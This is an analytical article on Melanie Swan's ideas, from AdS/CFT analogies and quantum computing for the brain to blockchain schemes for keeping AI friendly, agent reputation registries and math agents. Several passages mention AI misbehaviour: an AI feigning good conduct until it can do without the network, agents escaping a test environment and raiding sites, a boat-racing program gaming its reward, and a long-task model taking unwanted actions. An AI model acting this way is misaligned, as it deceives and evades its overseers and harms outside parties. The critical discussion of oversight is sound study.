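The dictionary is useful because a problem that is hard on one side can be easy on the other. When the particles on the surface interact strongly, the usual methods of calculation fail, but the matching problem in the interior involves weak gravity, and physicists can often solve it. In 2005 Pavel Kovtun, Dam Thanh Son and Andrei Starinets used black holes in the interior to calculate how easily a strongly interacting fluid flows. They found that the ratio of its viscosity to its entropy density was 1/4π in physicists' units. Experimenters make a brief fluid of quarks and gluons by smashing gold or lead nuclei together, and their estimates of its ratio are not far above that figure.

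Even this success was approximate. The theory that Kovtun and his colleagues could solve is similar to the real theory of quarks but not the same, and the universe does not have the shape of anti-de Sitter space.

The correspondence also has a real connection with computing. In 2015 physicists found that it works like an error-correcting code, in which information about the interior is spread over the boundary and survives the loss of part of that boundary. Quantum computers need such codes because qubits are easily disturbed. The 2020 book has a separate part on these codes, before a final chapter on an "AdS/Smart Network correspondence".

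That last step is an analogy. Maldacena's proposal applies to conformal field theories, and a supply chain or a stock exchange is not one, so the equations of AdS/CFT give no reason to expect that either has an equivalent theory with gravity. The analogy is attractive because it would turn an unmanageable problem about a crowded network into a simpler one in a different number of dimensions. Swan returned to the correspondence in 2023, when she used its equations as data.

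### Quantum computing for the brain

Mikhail Lebedev, a neurophysiologist in Moscow who develops brain-machine interfaces, joined Swan, dos Santos and Witte to write *Quantum Computing for the Brain* (2022). Its central claim is that the brain is "the killer application for quantum computing", because no other system is as complex, changeable and poorly understood.

This is mostly a claim about tools, and it does not require the brain to be a quantum computer. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that any quantum superposition of a neuron firing and not firing would vanish within about a ten-trillionth of a second, while a neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to fire. Even if he was right, a quantum computer might still be useful for analysing brain scans, just as an ordinary computer is useful for forecasting weather.

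Complexity alone, however, is a poor reason to expect it. A brain scan might consist of a million small cubes, each with a brightness value. In principle, 20 qubits can hold all these values at once, because 20 qubits have just over a million possible combinations. But the scan is ordinary data, and loading it generally takes about a million steps. Measuring the qubits yields only 20 bits, so the user has to repeat the whole procedure many times to learn much. Quantum machine learning can avoid these problems when the data have a suitable structure, but researchers would have to show that brain data do. The case is stronger for simulating the molecules in a synapse, the junction between two neurons, because molecules follow quantum rules.

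The book also contains an "AdS/Brain correspondence". The brain works on many scales, from ions and molecules through synapses and neurons to brain-wide networks, and neuroscientists have trouble relating one scale to the next. The theory treats neighbouring scales as if they were the interior and the boundary in Maldacena's proposal, so that activity at one scale could be translated into activity at another.

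Tad Hogg of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, in an endorsement on the publisher's page, wrote that the book approaches the brain through "metaphorical connections" to information technologies and theories in physics, and that it speculates about how these might advance neurobiology. His description is careful for an endorsement, and it seems right. The correspondence between gravity and field theory is a precise conjecture that physicists use to calculate numbers, while the one between neurons and synapses is so far only a suggestion for research. Horst Treiblmaier, a business scholar in Vienna, was more enthusiastic and called the book a tour de force, as he had the 2020 one. Publishers choose endorsements to sell books, so neither man's comments are a substitute for an independent review.

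A metaphor can still lead to a testable theory. Surgeons treating severe epilepsy sometimes place electrodes both on the surface of the brain and deep inside it. Researchers could write an AdS/Brain dictionary, fit it to recordings from some patients, and use it to predict other patients' deep signals from their surface signals. Because surface and deep signals are related anyway, success would support the theory only if the dictionary predicted better than an ordinary statistical model given the same data.

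A more demanding test would use a formula that Shinsei Ryu and Tadashi Takayanagi proposed in 2006. In AdS/CFT, the entanglement between one region of the boundary and the rest is proportional to the area of the smallest surface in the interior that closes off the region. A brain version would need an equivalent of area, and would then have to predict how much information one patch of cortex shares with the others. If measurements contradicted the prediction, that form of the AdS/Brain theory would be wrong.

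## Her views on AI alignment and her recent work

By 2015, Swan was writing about how to keep advanced AI friendly to people. Most of her work then was on blockchain, which was also her main answer to this problem. AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend and value, was still a small field. She treated alignment largely as a problem about transactions. An AI would need things from others, and a network could withhold them if the AI had behaved badly. By 2023, she had turned to mathematics and to teaching AI systems human values.

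### Many kinds of mind

Swan (2015) answered Edge's annual question for 2015, about machines that think, with *We Should Consider The Future World As One Of Multi-Species Intelligence*. She imagined a world of ordinary people, people with brain implants, uploaded minds, corporations and many sorts of AI. She expected machines to think differently from people because they had not evolved to compete for mates, status and resources, at least not in the same way. She also expected their memory to differ. People forget, which allows them to forgive and start again, but a machine can recall the smallest detail of an old offence.

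Swan wanted a way for very different minds to deal with each other even if they never understood each other. She argued that on a blockchain, each party has to understand only the code. She also hoped that humans and machines would be on an equal footing and share a common aim, which she took to be growth. She thought it was a mistake to ask whether machines would be friendly or unfriendly.

A common aim does not prevent conflict, though. Two companies that both want to grow may fight over the same customers, and an AI that wants more computing power may need the electricity that a town is using. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to acquire resources, since resources help with most goals. If he was right, AIs could compete with us for resources even though they lack our evolved greed.

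### The brain as a corporation

Swan's most elaborate proposal, in the article *Blockchain Thinking* (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, December 2015), was to build a mind along the lines of a decentralised autonomous corporation. This is an organisation run by smart contracts. It posts its rules on a blockchain, raises money, sells services and pays its own costs without a manager.

Suppose such a mind meets an old friend. It looks up its memories of her, each of which has its own blockchain record pointing to a file stored elsewhere. Several computers hold copies of the file, and earlier versions remain available, as on GitHub. Many computers then share the work of deciding what to do. The output might be a greeting, a payment or a new smart contract. The parts of the mind would keep records for one another instead of relying on outside miners, and "proof of intelligence", such as coming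 up with a new idea, might replace the miners' intensive calculations.

Swan called this highly speculative and left aside whether anyone could build it. One difficulty is that brains do not seem to store memories as separate files, and recalling a memory can change it. A hash would show whether a memory file had changed since it was recorded, but not whether the original memory was accurate.

Smart contracts would also hold the mind's utility function, a formula for how well it is meeting its goals. Swan's simplest example for a human is 0.33 sleep + 0.33 work + 0.33 play. She meant it to describe a balanced day, and said a fuller version would need to measure quality as well as time. But if the three variables are hours, someone who sleeps for 24 hours gets the same score as someone who spends eight hours on each activity. The formula is a small example of why alignment is hard, because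 it looks like what Swan wanted, but a system that maximised it could do something she plainly did not want.

### How a ledger would restrain an AI

Swan gave four reasons in the article for thinking that blockchains could keep AI friendly. The first three were that machines can read code, anyone can inspect the public record, and a smart contract cannot change its behaviour once it is running. The fourth, which she considered the most important, was reputation.

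An AI would need the network to prove its identity, move money and get access to resources, so one with a bad reputation could do very little. To rent a thousand processors, for example, it would send a transaction to the network, which would check its reputation as well as its signature and funds. If other members had reported it for fraud, the network would refuse. Swan added that it would not matter if a malicious AI only pretended to be good, because the incentives would make it behave well anyway.

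Someone still has to decide what counts as good. In an undated text on Arizona State University's law school site, Swan proposed that an agent's own community should vouch for it and earn rewards for vouching correctly. She wanted to avoid imposing a single morality on everyone. Her proposal leaves room for different moral views, but a community can also vouch for a member who treats outsiders badly. She did not explain who would decide whether the vouching had been correct.

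The argument about pretence holds only while the AI needs its reputation. A borrower can repay small loans for years to get a large one and disappear with it, and an AI might behave well until it had enough money or computing power to do without the network's approval. The network also cannot control what happens outside it, such as an AI breaking into a data centre instead of renting processors.

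Her point about unchangeable code applies to the contract, not to the AI using it. She blurred this difference in her Edge essay from the end of 2015, where she described smart contracts as a form of self-operating artificial intelligence. A contract that pays a farmer when it doesn't rain is predictable because it follows one rule and doesn't learn. A neural network can send valid transactions to that contract for reasons that aren't recorded on the ledger.

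Swan was more careful about these ideas than her enthusiasm suggests. In a shorter version of the brain article for IEET, she acknowledged objections and claimed only that blockchains could encourage certain kinds of behaviour. In her Edge essay on thinking machines, she wrote that blockchains were "perhaps not a full answer".

### A reputation system for AI agents

About ten years later, programmers built something similar. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a draft Ethereum standard for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. It has one registry for agents' identities, one for feedback from their clients and one for independent checks of their work. An agent looking for a translator could consult the feedback before hiring one it had never dealt with. The identity and feedback registries went live on Ethereum in January 2026.

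In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and feedback record on three blockchains up to 13 May. They looked for a working service behind each registration and for evidence that reviewers had dealt with the agents they rated. They also traced the money in reviewers' accounts and flagged reviewers as coordinated when the same source had first funded their accounts.

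| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

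The scores were also hard to compare because some reviewers used a scale of 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100, sometimes under the same label, and some entered an agent's revenue in dollars. An agent's reputation on one blockchain did not correlate significantly with its reputation on another. Xiong and colleagues concluded that the feedback registry could not yet serve as a signal of trust.

Shared funding is only indirect evidence of coordination, since a company might have an innocent reason to fund many accounts. The lack of evidence for the reviews is harder to explain. However, ERC-8004 is only a partial test of Swan's idea, because it leaves each user to decide whom to deal with, whereas she wanted the network itself to block bad agents. She also wanted to reward people for vouching correctly, and reviewers on ERC-8004 have nothing at stake. But a network that refused transactions based on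 scores like these would be worse than one that ignored them, because it would shut out honest newcomers and let in anyone with enough friendly accounts.

*AgentValve* (2026) proposes a remedy closer to peer vouching, in which trust is a limited quantity that agents extend to one another. Someone who creates a thousand fake agents can have them trust each other without limit, but that does not increase the trust honest agents have extended to the group. This limits the damage fake agents can do, though it depends on honest agents judging well whom to trust.

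### Checking what an agent did

Other people now want to use blockchain technology to verify an agent's actions, not its character. The Advanced AI Society, an industry group led by Tricia Wang, has written a standard called Proof-of-Control. According to Linux Foundation Decentralized Trust's *Who's Watching the Machines?* (2026), the notice for the standard's September launch, Proof-of-Control provides evidence that an agent stayed within the controls it was given and ties the agent to a known operator. Anyone could check the evidence without relying on the operator's word.

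If a traveller lets an agent spend up to $500 on a flight, a record of this kind could prove that the agent paid an airline $480 and did nothing else with the money. It could not show that the flight or the spending limit was sensible. This is a much more modest claim than Swan's hope that a ledger would make AI benevolent, but it is more believable. The approach also drops the anonymity in her scheme, which let agents conceal their identities and rely on their reputations.

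Roberts (2026) presents the case for the standard in a Fortune column, *The AI industry 'hates crypto people'*. Wang told him that people cannot supervise trillions of machine transactions, so machines will have to, and that the public should not have to trust either the AI companies or a single outside monitor. Her group would use shared ledgers and zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Roberts admits that this can look self-serving, since several of the group's members come from the cryptocurrency business, but he points out that its advisers include the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and that the Linux Foundation, a respected non-profit, hosts the standard.

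The foundation's support is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it also backs approaches that do not need a blockchain. In June the Linux Foundation (2026) announced plans for an Agent Name Service, which would identify agents through the Domain Name System, the directory that browsers use to find websites. A third project, TRACE, uses computer hardware to authenticate records of what an agent did. Intel, AMD and Microsoft supported its development, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*. Schuster's objection to putting houses on a blockchain applies here too. If a known company is responsible for an agent, a signed record in an ordinary database may be enough. A shared ledger is most useful when companies do not trust one another to keep the records.

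Roberts' example also shows the limits of such records. He mentions OpenAI agents that escaped from a closed test environment and raided other organisations' sites. Proof-of-Control might have made the escape easier to notice, but sites that did not ask visitors for proof would have been just as exposed.

### AI Math Agents

In July 2023 Swan returned to AI with a paper written with Takashi Kido, Eric Roland and Renato P. dos Santos, her co-author on the quantum computing books. It was about "Math Agents", AI systems that find equations, convert them into usable forms and work with them. Swan and her co-authors thought that AI's use of formal languages would matter more than chatbots, the subject of most public discussion that year. A formal language, such as mathematics or computer code, has exact rules about what counts as a valid expression. Unlike an English sentence, which can be persuasive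 even when it is wrong, a proof can be checked against those rules.

They used a GPT model to turn equations from published papers into LaTeX, a standard way of typing mathematics, and into Python code. They then made a mathematical embedding of 476 equations, including some from the AdS/CFT correspondence. An embedding gives each equation a position in space, written as a list of numbers. With only two numbers, one equation might be at (0.9, 0.1), a rearranged version at (0.8, 0.2) and an unrelated one at (0.1, 0.9). Real embeddings use hundreds of numbers or more, so another program flattens them into a map on which people can look for clusters.

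The authors hoped that researchers could eventually explore whole fields of mathematics in this way, moving from "big data" to "big math". The embedding showed that software can put a few hundred equations on one map, but it is less clear what closeness on the map means. Newton's F = ma and Ohm's law, V = IR, both set one quantity equal to the product of two others, but they are about different things. Whether they should be neighbours depends on what the user wants to know. Equations from one paper also tend to share notation, so a cluster may show only that the same people wrote them. A useful test would be to hide some known derivations between equations and see whether the map predicts them better than a count of shared symbols does.

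The other half of the paper was about genetics, with Alzheimer's disease as a main target. Swan and her co-authors analysed two people's genomes and eventually wanted to apply equations from physics to disease models and similar genetic data.

Two genomes are enough to try out software and list which known risk variants each person carries, but not to show that a variant causes Alzheimer's, or even that it is more common among people with the disease. If 20% of patients and 15% of healthy people carried a variant, researchers would need about 900 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Two people are also too few to show that an equation from physics describes how brains age, since almost any flexible model can fit two cases. The vitamin B study was nearly as small, but it did measure what happened when people changed their vitamins.

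The thesis about formal languages has held up much better than the genetics. In July 2024, a year after the paper, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language whose software checks each step against the rules of logic. People can therefore rely on the proofs without trusting the AI that found them, which is the advantage Swan and her co-authors saw in mathematics.

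It is not a success for mathematical embedding, however, because Lean checks proofs, while an embedding only suggests that two equations are alike. In 2025, AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard at the same contest with proofs in ordinary mathematical English, so formal languages are less essential than the thesis implies.

Swan and her co-authors also suggested that mathematical certification could help with alignment. It can help with properties that someone can state exactly, such as that a program never reads another user's files. But nobody has stated exactly what people value, and a proof about the wrong statement would be as bad a guide as the formula for sleep, work and play.

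### Registries, learned values and human-AI entities

Also in July 2023, Swan set out a three-stage scheme for AI ethics. Governments would first regulate AI systems and set up registries of them. AI systems would then become aligned by learning human values. Finally, people and AI systems would form responsible human-AI entities, her term for a person and an AI system acting as one unit. The third stage takes up the "symbiosis" she had hoped for in 2015. The second departs from her earlier idea of using a blockchain to make even a malicious AI behave, since an AI that had learned good values would not be malicious.

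Starting with registries is sensible, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 provides for a public database of high-risk systems. Experience with ERC-8004 suggests that somebody has to check a registry's entries.

Swan said the second stage was needed because AI is not socially responsible, and that it is not because the people whose text it learns from are not. If she is right, better text should produce better behaviour, and there is some evidence that it does. In 2022 the AI company Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which a model criticises its own answers against written principles, rewrites them and learns from the new versions. An AI then judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and the model learns from those judgements too. The resulting models gave fewer harmful answers, though this does not prove that they had learned values and not just habits of speech.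 It does mean that developers can write better text, or have a model write it, without waiting for humanity to improve.

But human text is only part of the explanation. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, by rewarding it for points. Instead of finishing the race, the program drove in circles to hit the same targets repeatedly, crashing into other boats and catching fire, and it scored higher than human players on average. It had learned nothing from human writing. It behaved this way because its designers had rewarded points when they wanted it to win the race. Language models are also trained with rewards, so they can acquire faults that don't come from human writing.

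This would be a problem especially for a human-AI entity. A person who acts as one unit with an AI shares responsibility for what the AI does, and so has to notice when it is pursuing a reward instead of their common aim.

Swan also claimed that rapid technological change automatically contributes to responsible AI. Recent experience at OpenAI counts against this. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's trouble with a model built to work on long tasks. The model's persistence helped it with difficult problems but also gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. During limited use by staff, it failed in ways that the tests before its release had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, improved the model's training and began monitoring its whole course of action before restoring limited use.

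Swan could reply that this is how progress helps, since people learned about the failures by using the new model and the next one should be safer. That has some merit, and OpenAI took the episode as support for releasing models in steps. But the improvement required staff to notice the failures, stop using the model and spend time on repairs, and a company in more of a hurry could have skipped all of that.

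The available record of Swan's publications, talks and posts ends in July 2023. She may have produced later work that the record misses, since much of her earlier work appeared on slides, blogs and conference pages that are easy to overlook.
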